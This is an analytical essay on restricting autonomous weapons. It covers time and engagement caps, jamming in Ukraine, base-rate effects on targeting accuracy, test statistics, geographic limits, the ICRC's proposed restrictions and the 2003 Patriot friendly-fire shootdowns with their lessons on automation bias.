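A good argument for caps is that they limit the damage from each weapon even if the estimate of its reliability is wrong. One objection is that autonomous weapons might fail so rarely that they cause less harm overall than weapons under human control. Scharre accepts that failures might be rarer, but doubts that anyone can estimate such small probabilities well. Before the *Challenger* disaster, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Even a correct estimate can be falsely reassuring, because a weapon with a 1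 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side in any encounter would do so hundreds of times over several million encounters.

### Timers, caps and self-destruction

A time limit stops a weapon from attacking after a set period. It doesn't make attacks within that period any more accurate, and it fails if someone enters the wrong time or the clock malfunctions. Software can also mishandle time in ways that testing misses. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Planners also need a safe place for a flying munition to land or crash when its time is up.

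An engagement cap limits the number of attacks. If the software counts only confirmed hits, a weapon that keeps missing will keep firing. Loading fewer missiles is more reliable, because a software fault cannot increase the number on board. However, a ship's missile defence that stopped after two engagements would leave the crew exposed to a third missile. Caps therefore suit weapons sent out to search for targets better than weapons that protect people from a salvo.

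Self-destruction means the weapon blows itself up after a set time. The mechanism may fail after weeks in mud or frost, and if it works, the explosion may injure someone nearby. Self-deactivation makes the weapon inert because it loses something it needs, typically battery power. This is simpler and causes no explosion, but a battery may last longer than expected, and the explosive stays in the ground. Someone who finds the weapon can't tell whether it is still live.

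Designers can give a mine both a self-destruction and a self-deactivation mechanism. Suppose self-destruction fails in 10% of mines and self-deactivation fails in 1%. If the failures are independent, one mine in 1,000 stays live, or ten in a field of 10,000. If one manufacturing defect can disable both mechanisms, the number could be much higher.

Cook also suggests limiting ACTUV by requiring it to contact an operator regularly. A daily check-in would cut its time without supervision from 90 days to one, provided that the vessel stops attacking when it misses a check-in. Scharre describes two riskier settings for when a vehicle loses its communications link. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle attacks only targets that people have approved, but may use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" vehicle may also attack targets that nobody has approved, so an enemy who jams its link removes human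 control without stopping the attacks.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows that jamming can quickly push armed forces towards weapons that need no link to an operator. At the start of 2025 such weapons were rare. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a study by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, which found that only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted in 2024 definitely used AI guidance. The software flew only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes 5 to 50 seconds at an assumed speed of 20 metres per second. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

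Jamming then made guidance without a link to the operator much more valuable. One Ukrainian pilot said that a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without AI assistance, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025). *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that the technology reached small short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range strike drones in 2026. These drones can complete a strike after the operator loses contact. If the operator has already chosen the target, the drone often operates unsupervised for less than a minute and is still semi-autonomous under the US definition.

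Some newer drones can operate without human contact. The Bumblebee, which Ukrainian forces use, can fly with or without a pilot, even under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Ukrainian investigators and commanders cited in Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), people had programmed the drone to fly to that station and choose its exact target there by itself, probably propane tanks. It hit a wall and exploded. The drones in its group had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that none of the roughly six drones was transmitting.

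The drone had no antenna, so it operated unsupervised for the whole flight and nobody could call it back. But the lack of contact did not by itself cause the deaths. Local air defence officials say Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks, and a working link would have protected the victims only if the operator had wanted to spare them. The case is better evidence that armed forces now use such weapons than that a shorter unsupervised period would have prevented this attack.

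Defensive jamming can also endanger the people it is meant to protect. On 2 December 2026, Russian drones killed 10 people in Kyiv and injured 59, according to *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10* (Heins, 2026). UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president. He said the city's defences blocked both satellite navigation and radio control, so Shahed attack drones were striking "practically 'at random'" under autonomous guidance. This is one official's account from the day of the attack, and it doesn't establish which drones caused which deaths. Jamming may still have saved lives overall by keeping other drones from their targets.

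The user of a weapon does not fully control how long it operates without human contact. A drone with two hours of fuel and a good radio link spends almost no time out of contact. But if the enemy jams the link after 20 minutes, the drone will operate unsupervised for the remaining 100 minutes unless it stops attacking. A cautious assessor should assume that the link fails right after launch.

Armed forces can counter jamming without making weapons autonomous. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Scharre argues that capable armed forces can also keep short-range, jam-resistant links to a person in a nearby vehicle, who approves each target. Both options limit range, and the second puts that person closer to the enemy.

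### How long one decision can cover later strikes

International humanitarian law sets no limit on the time between a decision to attack and the attack itself. Cook asks whether a human has still selected the target if the weapon finds and destroys it hours, days or weeks after being programmed. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, treats as open both when attackers must meet their legal duties and whether only humans can carry out those duties.

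How long a weapon may operate without human contact depends largely on whether a machine may lawfully verify a target. If it may, it can check again just before the strike, and the age of the human decision matters less. If only people may verify the target, their last check has to remain valid until impact. Sari and the ICRC disagree on whether people can complete that check before launch.

In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland argues that people must have at least enough information about an attack, and enough influence over the weapon, to meet their legal obligations. McFarland treats this as risk management, which includes guarding against a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop. But states have long tolerated some loss of control. Crews can't steer some missiles in flight, and armed forces leave mines unsupervised for long periods.

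Cook uses a similar argument against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which in 2014 demanded a means of rapidly aborting any attack. Cook argues that this would rule out weapons armies have always used, such as the sling, because a stone cannot be recalled once it is released. That is a fair reply for weapons that land within seconds or minutes, but it has little bearing on weapons that search for weeks. Mines are a closer precedent for those, and they hardly support letting weapons operate for long periods. Cook concludes that anti-personnel mines would probably fail a test of meaningful human control unless armies kept them away from civilians and removed them in time.

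The duty to call off an attack if a mistake becomes apparent is also hard to apply when the crew receives no information from the weapon, because it cannot learn of the mistake. The law requires only feasible precautions, so if the enemy jammed the link, the crew can argue that it had no way to stop the strike. A force that chose to build its drone without an antenna has a much weaker excuse, at least if a drone with a link could have done the job.

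## The environment in which the weapon is used

Even when nobody can call a weapon back, its user can still choose where and in what conditions to use it. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (ICRC, 2019) distinguishes a weapon's reliability, meaning how rarely it fails, from its predictability, meaning how well people can tell what it will do in a particular situation. Better engineering makes a munition that homes in on radars more reliable, but even one that never malfunctions may be unpredictable, because its target depends on which radars happen to be transmitting when it arrives. Its predictability therefore depends largely on where a commander uses it.

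### Measuring an environment

Words such as "remote" and "urban" are too vague to set limits on a weapon's use. Planners can estimate at least six features of the environment before an attack.

| Part | Possible measure | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Square kilometres within the weapon's reach | How many objects the weapon meets |
| Civilian density | Civilians and civilian objects per square kilometre | Harm from wrong strikes, and from the blast of correct ones |
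| Share of lawful targets | Lawful targets as a percentage of all objects the sensor detects | How many of the weapon's alarms are right |
| Rate of change | Arrivals, departures and changes of use per hour | How quickly the planners' information goes out of date |
| Sensor conditions | Visibility, light, viewing angle, clutter | How often the weapon misidentifies an object |
| Enemy deception | Decoys, jamming and false signals observed nearby | How far test results still apply |

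The effects of area and density multiply. Suppose there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the weapon wrongly flags 2% of them as military. Within a radius of 2 kilometres, it encounters about 25 civilian vehicles and wrongly flags one every two missions on average. Within 10 kilometres, five times the radius, it encounters about 630 and wrongly flags about 13 per mission, 25 times as many.

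Planners also have to consider which sensor the weapon uses. A thinly populated farming district may contain dozens of tractors that resemble armoured vehicles in infrared images, while a crowded market may contain nothing that resembles a radar signal. The market is still a bad place to use a radar-hunting munition if the enemy has put a radar beside it, because the blast would reach the stalls.

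Enemy deception is the hardest part to estimate, because the enemy can change it in response to the weapon. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists jamming, spoofing (feeding the weapon false signals) and the use of civilians as shields among the possible causes of failure. It adds that a failed system may keep running but behave very differently. The crew may then see no sign that anything is wrong.

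### Why a weapon can be acceptable at sea but not in a city

When a Phalanx gun is on a warship in the open ocean, almost everything that flies fast and low towards it is a missile, and the rounds that miss fall into the water. If the same gun with the same software were beside a city airport, it would also detect helicopters and airliners, and the rounds that missed would fall on streets.

When software flags an object as military, the chance that the flag is correct depends heavily on the share of lawful targets among the objects in the area. Suppose, for illustration, that image-recognition software correctly flags 95% of military objects and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. The table shows the results for 20,000 objects.

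| Share of objects that are military | Correct alarms | Wrong alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 9,500 | 200 | 98% |
| One in 10 | 1,900 | 360 | 84% |
| One in 50 | 380 | 392 | 49% |
| One in 200 | 95 | 398 | 19% |

The software is equally good in every row, but in the last one about four out of five attacks would hit civilian objects. Better detection would hardly help, since even if the software found all 100 military objects, only 20% of its alarms would be right. For 98% of its alarms to be right when one object in 200 is military, the software would have to cut the share of civilian objects it wrongly flags from 2% to 0.01%.

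This problem is not visible in a single accuracy figure. In the last row the software classifies 98% of all objects correctly, slightly more than the 96.5% in the first row, because nearly all the objects are civilian and it usually classifies those correctly. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy for a weapon that mostly attacks the wrong targets.

A commander can raise the share of lawful targets without changing the software, for example by sending the weapon only to a road that the enemy has closed to civilian traffic. The difference between sea and city is probably larger than the table shows, because the calculation uses the same error rates for both. In a city, buildings hide parts of objects and more things look like targets.

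The sea can also be a complex environment. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655 over a gulf that civilian aircraft crossed every day. Still, the users of most autonomous weapons can get to know one place well. A SIPRI survey that the ICRC cites found 49 weapon systems that met the ICRC's definition of autonomous, and the ICRC says the vast majority of such weapons are not mobile.

### When conditions differ from the training data

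Error rates such as 95% and 2% hold only in conditions like those in which engineers measured them. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program that failed when conditions changed (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Radar Sweep*, 2021). According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first analysed sensor data that showed one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it then had to find several missiles in data from a second sensor, pointed almost straight down, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

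The 90% in the headline was the program's own confidence in its answers, not the accuracy that the Air Force expected. That is worse for a supervisor, because a rule that lets a weapon attack only when its software is at least 85% confident filters out errors only if confidence falls when accuracy does. Here confidence apparently stayed high, so the rule would have let most of the errors through.

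The case is one officer's summary of a five-year-old experiment. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the drop. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, so the 25% figure doesn't indicate what current systems would score.

The cause is harder to remove. Simpson said it was the wrong training data. Mary Cummings, the engineer who ran the Tomahawk experiment, calls such software "brittle" and traces the problem to data with too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. Developers of driverless cars can fill such gaps by filming more pedestrians, but an air force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missile launchers from every angle and in all weathers, so it may have to use artificially generated images. These images help with conditions the designers thought of, but much less with those that nobody foresaw.

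Errors of this kind do the most damage where lawful targets are rare. In the worked example, fog might raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%. If half the objects are military, the share of alarms that are correct would then fall from 98% to 90%. If one in 200 is military, that share would fall from 19% to below 5%.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that users must know how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures affect a weapon's sensors. It compares this to a commander needing to know whether a guided bomb steers by satellite signals, which an enemy can fake, or by a laser, which smoke can block.

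Singapore's delegate told the CCW expert group, in a debate recorded by the United Nations, that operators can set mission limits but cannot determine the exact circumstances of an engagement, only the expected ones. Operators cannot control the weather, for example, but they can cancel a mission when the forecast is bad or program the weapon to stop attacking when visibility drops below a set distance.

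### What a clean test record proves

If a weapon's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After such a record, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. So after 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the weapon fails at most about 1% of the time. If it fails once in the 300 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

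A failure rate of 1% still allows ten wrong strikes in 1,000 engagements. In the earlier city example, the weapon can wrongly flag no more than 0.01% of civilian objects. To show that it meets this limit, testers would have to present it with about 30,000 civilian objects without a single wrong flag. Recognising 300 tanks is no evidence that the weapon won't mistake a bus for a target, so tests on tanks don't count towards this total.

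The trials must also be independent. Three hundred images of the same few vehicles, taken on one flight in the same light, may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

The result applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. If they spread 300 trials evenly over six combinations of light and weather, each combination gets 50 trials, and the upper bound for any one of them is about 6%. Four kinds of terrain, three of weather, two of light and three viewing angles make 72 combinations, and running 300 trials of each would take 21,600 trials. Simulation can supply many of these cheaply, but the bound then applies to the simulation. This is some reason to favor a small drafting change that Australia's delegate supported in a United Nations debate, which would put the word "realistic" back into a paragraph on simulations.

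No number of trials can give such a bound for enemy deception, because the formula assumes that the weapon will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in testing. An enemy will look for decoys that the tests did not include.

The amount of testing a weapon needs also depends on what it replaces. In a study of how the US Air Force tests AI, the National Academies write that users will judge a system with AI against its performance before AI. A 1% rate of wrong strikes may be better than that of unguided artillery but worse than that of strikes a careful person approves one at a time.

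### Geographic limits and operational design domains

A geographic limit restricts the weapon to attacking inside a boundary, typically a circle or polygon on a map. This requires the weapon to track its own position. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the weapon has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows with time. If the error grows by one kilometre an hour, a munition that has flown for half an hour without satellite navigation may be 500 metres outside the boundary when its software calculates that it is on the boundary. Planners then have to draw the boundary inside the area they have checked, with a margin of at least 500 metres plus the distance that fragments travel.

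A geographic boundary also restricts only the weapon's position. Engineers of automated driving use a broader idea, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which designers intend a car to drive itself, such as below a certain speed on motorways in daylight and dry weather. When the car leaves those conditions, it must hand over to the driver or come to a safe stop. For a weapon, the domain might be open sea at least 50 kilometres from any shipping lane, with visibility above five kilometres and working satellite navigation, for up to two hours. Outside those conditions, the weapon would have to stop attacking.

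The idea of restricting a machine to a defined domain transfers imperfectly from cars to weapons. A car can measure rain and identify the road it is on, but a weapon can detect that civilians have arrived only by using the same recognition software that may be failing. A munition in flight also can't stop and wait, as a car can by pulling over. And an enemy gains by luring a weapon out of its domain, or by making its sensors indicate that it is still inside.

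A boundary that was correct when it was set can become dangerous if the front line moves. For example, a crew might draw a box two kilometres beyond the front, send in a munition that attacks tanks, and lose contact with it. If the crew's own brigade then advances three kilometres, its tanks are inside the box. Russia and Ukraine both use tanks of the T-72 family, which a target profile based on shape may not tell apart, so the boundary may have been the brigade's only protection.

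One remedy is to set the near edge of the box further away than the front could move while the weapon is out of contact. If a breakthrough could advance at 5 kilometres an hour and the weapon may operate alone for two hours, the margin is 10 kilometres. This would rule out attacks on the nearest enemy tanks, which are often the most urgent targets. Designers could also program the box to shrink from the near side as time passes, which would keep those targets available for the first few minutes.

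A 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI, which Defina summarises in Grounded Curiosity, lists keeping civilians out of the area for the duration of an operation as one way to control the environment. This is difficult to do. Some people go back to feed animals or fetch medicine, and others flee through the area because the fighting has cut off every other route. Those who return despite a warning are still civilians, so an evacuation order doesn't make everyone who remains a lawful target.

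Suppose a cleared zone contains 20 military vehicles and nothing else. The weapon from the worked example flags 19 of them and raises no false alarms. Then the next town falls, and 1,000 cars drive through the zone. The weapon wrongly flags about 20 of the cars, so about half its alarms are now wrong, although its software and the zone's boundary haven't changed.

The history of landmines suggests that keeping civilians out of an area is unreliable over long periods. A 1996 protocol required fencing, monitoring and other measures to protect civilians from mines. According to the ICRC, most states judged these measures insufficient for anti-personnel mines and agreed in 1997 to ban them. It is much easier to keep civilians away from a weapon that operates for an hour while someone watches the roads. Such a weapon could also hold fire whenever it detects an object that planners did not expect,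 without having to identify it. An enemy could exploit this, for example by driving civilian cars into the zone, but the result would be missed targets rather than civilian deaths.

States disagree about geographic limits. The ICRC's delegate pointed out in the United Nations debate that the measures before the CCW expert group set no maximum area. China's delegate nevertheless called the references to scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting", because different battles call for different approaches. No single maximum could suit both 100 square kilometres of ocean and one square kilometre of a town. This is a good reason to set different limits for different environments rather than to have none.

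### Only targets that are military by nature

A failed boundary does less harm if the weapon can attack only a few kinds of object. International humanitarian law recognises four ways an object can be a military objective. A tank or warship is military by nature. A hill may qualify because of its location, a hotel because troops are using it, and a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it, which the law calls its purpose. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It repeated this request in August 2026, after the CCW expert group had removed a similar limit from its draft.

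The ICRC argues that people must complete their legal checks before activating the weapon, so the user must be satisfied by then that every object that could trigger a strike will be a lawful target when the strike happens. This is feasible only if the object's legal status is likely to stay the same. A tank's status is likely to stay the same over three hours. A bus that carries soldiers is a lawful target only during that use, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. Purpose is even harder to assess because it depends on the enemy's intentions, which no sensor can measure.

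Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. A weapon that reacts to the sound and movement of a certain type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. But if a weapon targets utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, it seriously endangers families fleeing in similar trucks.

The restriction would not make every permitted strike lawful. Russia, China, India and Iran all operate Kilo-class submarines, so a weapon that recognises the class perfectly could still sink one belonging to a country outside the war. Destroying an abandoned tank may bring no military advantage, and destroying a tank beside a hospital may cause excessive harm. The ICRC accepts that some problems would remain, so it also wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects.

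States that resist such rules have mostly made general objections. In the United Nations debate, Israel's delegate said that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities, and asked the group to present its measures as tools to use "where appropriate". Some delegations opposed concepts that existing law does not contain, particularly human control (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Russia had earlier said that the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" has no general relation to international law, and Israel and the United States also opposed the phrase.

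The objection has a sound legal basis when applied to target types. The law lets a force attack a bus while it carries soldiers, so a rule that forbids one kind of weapon from doing so adds to the law. The ICRC largely concedes this, since it describes its proposals as additional to existing humanitarian law. The dispute is then about whether states should adopt a new rule, and the rule's absence from current law doesn't answer that question.

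A rule that protects ordinary vehicles from autonomous weapons also gives a military advantage to the side that uses such vehicles. Armies move much of their ammunition in ordinary trucks, and an insurgent force in pickups may own almost nothing that is military by nature. People could still attack these vehicles with other weapons, so the advantage arises mainly where jamming prevents a person from approving each strike. But ordinary trucks are also the targets that a weapon is most likely to confuse with civilian vehicles, so the rule prevents the strikes that would most often be mistaken.

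### People as targets

The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed treaty wording covers any weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. A weapon that attacks tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crew. A soldier on a motorcycle is a difficult case, because the rider makes up much of what the sensor detects.

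A person's legal status can change within seconds. Attackers must spare soldiers who surrender or whose wounds leave them defenceless, and the ICRC doubts that any target profile could cover all the ways people show that they are surrendering or defenceless. In sensor data, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder it. States disagree even about the white flag, which Belgium and France regard as surrender and Canada and the United States regard as a wish to negotiate.

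Civilians pose a similar problem, since they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants to sell them but is a lawful target during the theft if he wants to help the enemy, and a camera cannot detect his intent.

The ICRC adds that swarms of such weapons could leave no survivors, because they would keep striking wounded soldiers. Depending on how a commander used the swarms, their use could violate the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be left alive.

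Soldiers also misread surrender, particularly when they fear for their lives, and a machine could wait longer than they can. Finland's delegate argued similarly in the United Nations debate that every weapon reaches a point after which people can no longer abort the attack, but that software on board an autonomous weapon still could. This would be an advantage if the software recognised surrender reliably. At present, the weapon would have to correct a mistake that its own recognition software may have caused.

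If software someday recognised surrender better than soldiers do, the ICRC's argument from error would be much weaker. In its working paper, the ICRC also gives reasons that don't depend on error rates. Police forces could adopt weapons that target people, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and armed groups or criminals could acquire such weapons. The ICRC wants states to ban these weapons before armies field them, on the model of the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which no one had yet used in war. There may be little time left for that, because by 2019 some countries already had sentry guns that found human targets by themselves and needed a person only for permission to fire.

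## The skill and workload of operators

A long intervention window and a well-chosen area help only if the operator can tell that something is wrong. Rank, years of service and certificates are poor guides to that ability. An examiner could measure five better indicators.

| Part of operator quality | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the weapon's limits | Share of its known failure types that the operator can describe and recognise |
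| Detection of its errors | Share of planted errors the operator catches, and share of correct outputs the operator wrongly rejects |
| Practice in rare failures | Number of unannounced failures the operator has handled in recent exercises |
| Workload | Share of the time the operator is already busy when a new alert arrives |
| Authority to refuse | Whether the operator alone may hold fire, and how often operators do so |

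Tests of how well operators detect the weapon's errors should count how often they reject real alarms as well as false ones, because an operator who rejected every alarm would catch all the errors but leave the force undefended. Nearly every operator is formally allowed to hold fire, so a measure of authority should also include how often operators refuse a shot. If exercises include false alarms and nobody ever refuses a shot, the authority probably exists only on paper.

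### How Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft

The Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it is an autonomous weapon that fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode.

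During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units, each with its own radar and launchers. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none of the missiles caused damage. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

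The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They received no reply and fired.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It lists eight contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The battery's software used criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the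 airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft could answer. The Army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command blamed the transponder and found no negligence by the crew. But the Defense Science Board writes that the identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises, so a track's failure to answer was weak evidence that it was hostile. The board counted roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile. If 5% of those flights failed to answer (an illustrative figure), there would be 200 such flights for every missile.

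After this accident, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready, which gave people a chance to take a second look.

It failed when the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. According to Hawley, the missile did not exist, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire immediately. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, instead found a US Navy F/A-18, and the strike killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

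Central Command's summary gives a different sequence. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In both accounts, nobody made an independent check. Three matching reports are much weaker evidence than they seem if they all come from the same type of radar and software.

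Accounts of the aftermath also differ. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Both can be true if commanders did not follow the recommendation.

Sources also give different dates for the shootdowns. The Patriot hit the Tornado at 23:48 GMT on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. An article in The Salt Lake Tribune wrongly gives 25 March. Official accounts put the loss of the F/A-18 on 2 April. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a record that users can edit, gives 00:45 local time on 3 April. That was still the evening of 2 April in GMT, so the two dates are compatible.

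Sharkey's explanation, that people had too little time to veto, fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the person in charge in the F/A-18 case did not realise that the order would fire the weapon.

### What the Army taught its crews and what it changed

The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly one in 20,000. But US units carried out only 11 engagements, so these two made up 18% of the total. As in the city example, a low error rate per object can still produce many wrong attacks when real targets are rare.

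The crews could hardly have learned from experience how to avoid wrongful engagements, so that practice has to come from exercises. The 60 fire units had two wrongful engagements in 30 days of fighting, or one per 900 unit-days. At that rate, a single crew would expect one in about two and a half years of fighting.

Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had repeatedly shown the Patriot air defence system's software misclassifying aircraft, but that the crews' training and procedures never covered the problem. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts. The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. According to a leaked Army presentation described by the television station CBS-11, a battery in Jordan had seen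 false missile tracks before the invasion of Iraq, and the Army did not share this information.

Success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged complacency in the Army. Convinced that Patriot's automatic mode worked, it then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. By 2003 the Patriot community's culture included, in Hawley's words, "trusting the system without question".

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the units fired no more missiles during the campaign. The restriction prevented further mistakes, but units often can't get permission in time to intercept a ballistic missile. Hawley thinks the Patriots were lucky that no more enemy missiles came.

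The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the software's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and operators still left their posts before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

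### Crews that set their own rules

The Navy's Aegis system also has automatic modes, but gives crews more influence over what the automation does. Scharre, who visited the Aegis training centre, says crews write "doctrine statements", rules that determine which tracks the system may engage and how much human approval it needs. A rule can depend on a track's speed, altitude and direction, for example. Crews test these rules before using them, and the captain decides when to activate them. A separate switch blocks all firing.

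Writing engagement rules, as Aegis crews do, gives operators practice with the weapon's limits. A crew writing a rule that excludes airliners has to consider how an airliner might look like a missile. The Patriot's automatic mode, which Hawley calls mostly all-or-none, gave operators few such chances to shape the engagement. With Aegis-style rules, a Patriot crew might have narrowed the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

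The comparison does not prove that the Navy's practice prevents accidents. The *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, and its crew overrode a correct identification. Crews can also write bad rules. Still, a crew that has tested its own rules is better able to recognize when they might fail.

### Automation bias, loss of vigilance and skill decay

Automation bias can lead operators to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm (an error of omission). If a weapon fires unless the operator stops it, accepting a wrong target is probably easier, because the operator only has to do nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action.

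Vigilance declines because watching a screen on which almost nothing happens is mentally tiring, and people do it badly for long periods. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study of the Patriot accidents, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator in that position may have stopped taking in what the machine shows, even if they don't trust it too much. They then have to work out what is happening before making a decision, which uses up much of the time available to intervene.

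Operators' skills decay over time if they seldom make engagement decisions themselves. With less practice, they become slower to notice an abnormal situation and to take over. Hawley compares them to pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls. Simulators help, but exercise designers find it hard to reproduce the extreme situations in which operators most need to intervene.

Better automation can make all three problems worse. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a weapon misidentifies 10 targets in 1,000 and its operator catches 80% of these errors, so two get through. An improved version misidentifies only one in 1,000, but the operator has stopped expecting errors and catches just 20%, so an average of 0.8 get through. The improved weapon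 is still safer, but the number of errors that get through has fallen only by a factor of 2.5, while the number the machine makes has fallen by a factor of ten. Someone who assumed the operator was as alert as before would expect 0.2 errors to get through, a quarter of the actual number.

### Experiments on reliance on AI advice

In 2022, two of the three researchers behind the West Point study gave the same aircraft-identification task to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant classified ten aircraft and could revise most answers after receiving advice that was as likely to be wrong as right.

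The researchers combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People in the middle of the index relied on AI most. With other factors held constant, they had a 25% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 20% for people at the bottom and 16% for people at the top.

The differences are modest, and the top of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer is also not necessarily an error, because the advice was right half the time.

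The 2025 cadet study measured errors more directly. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The statistical model behind these estimates adjusts for practice scores, which partly answers the objection that the civilians did worse because they were guessing.

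The study doesn't show that lessons about AI caused the gap. The index of AI background did not predict errors in this comparison. General military training, West Point's selection of applicants or the three years between the two surveys could also explain the gap.

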